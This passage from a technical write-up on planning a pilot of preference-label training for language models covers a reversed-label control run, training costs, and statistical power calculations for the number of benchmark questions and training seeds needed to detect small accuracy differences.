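An extra training run with reversed labels is a useful control. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50,000 pairs in which its own answers were labeled as preferred over those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, but fell by 0.7 when the labels were reversed. If a pilot's reversed run does as well as the others, either the labels contain little information or the benchmarks can't detect it.

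Equalising the quality gap in the pilot removes one of a pool's main practical advantages, its wider gap. The result shows what the source of the completions contributes by itself, so a team choosing between complete designs should also train on each design as it would actually build it.

With 12 main training runs, the pilot is hard to justify for a single dataset whose labels cost $865. It makes more sense for a team that will use the same recipe repeatedly.

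### How many test questions does a two-point difference need?

Suppose the pilot should have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level. Both models answer the same questions. Let *D* be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and *d* the true difference in accuracy. The number of questions needed is about:

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{D-d^2}{d^2}$$

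| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions, models differ on 10% | 2,000 |
| Same questions, models differ on 20% | 3,900 |
| Same questions, models differ on 30% | 5,900 |
| Different questions for each model, both near 50% accuracy | 9,800 |

Two models trained from the same starting point get many of the same questions right and wrong, so testing both on the same questions makes a difference between them much easier to detect. But most single benchmarks are still too small to detect small differences reliably. With 805 questions, the size of AlpacaEval 2, and models that differ on 20% of them, the smallest difference the pilot could reliably detect is about 4.4 points. Detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many questions as detecting a two-point difference.

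These figures leave out the variation between training runs. Suppose that rerunning an arm with a new random seed changes its true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With *r* runs per arm, the variance of the difference between two arms, in squared points, is roughly:

$$\frac{2\times0.5^2}{r}+\frac{10{,}000\,(D-d^2)}{n}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, this variance must be no more than 0.51. One training run per arm contributes 0.50, so the evaluation would need about 200,000 questions. Three runs per arm contribute 0.17, and with *D* at 20%, about 5,800 questions are enough. Once a benchmark has a few thousand questions, adding training runs therefore helps more than adding questions. The pilot makes three comparisons, which increases the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by three to correct for this raises the three-run requirement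 to about 9,300 questions.

GSM8K, MATH and IFEval together have 6,860 test questions, but 5,000 of them come from MATH, so pooling the questions would mostly measure mathematics. Averaging the three benchmark scores equally would make the result depend heavily on IFEval's 541 prompts, and at *D* = 20% the average would be only as precise as a score on about 3,200 questions. The team would do better to add more instruction-following and chat prompts, and to have a grader unrelated to the judge score the chat answers.
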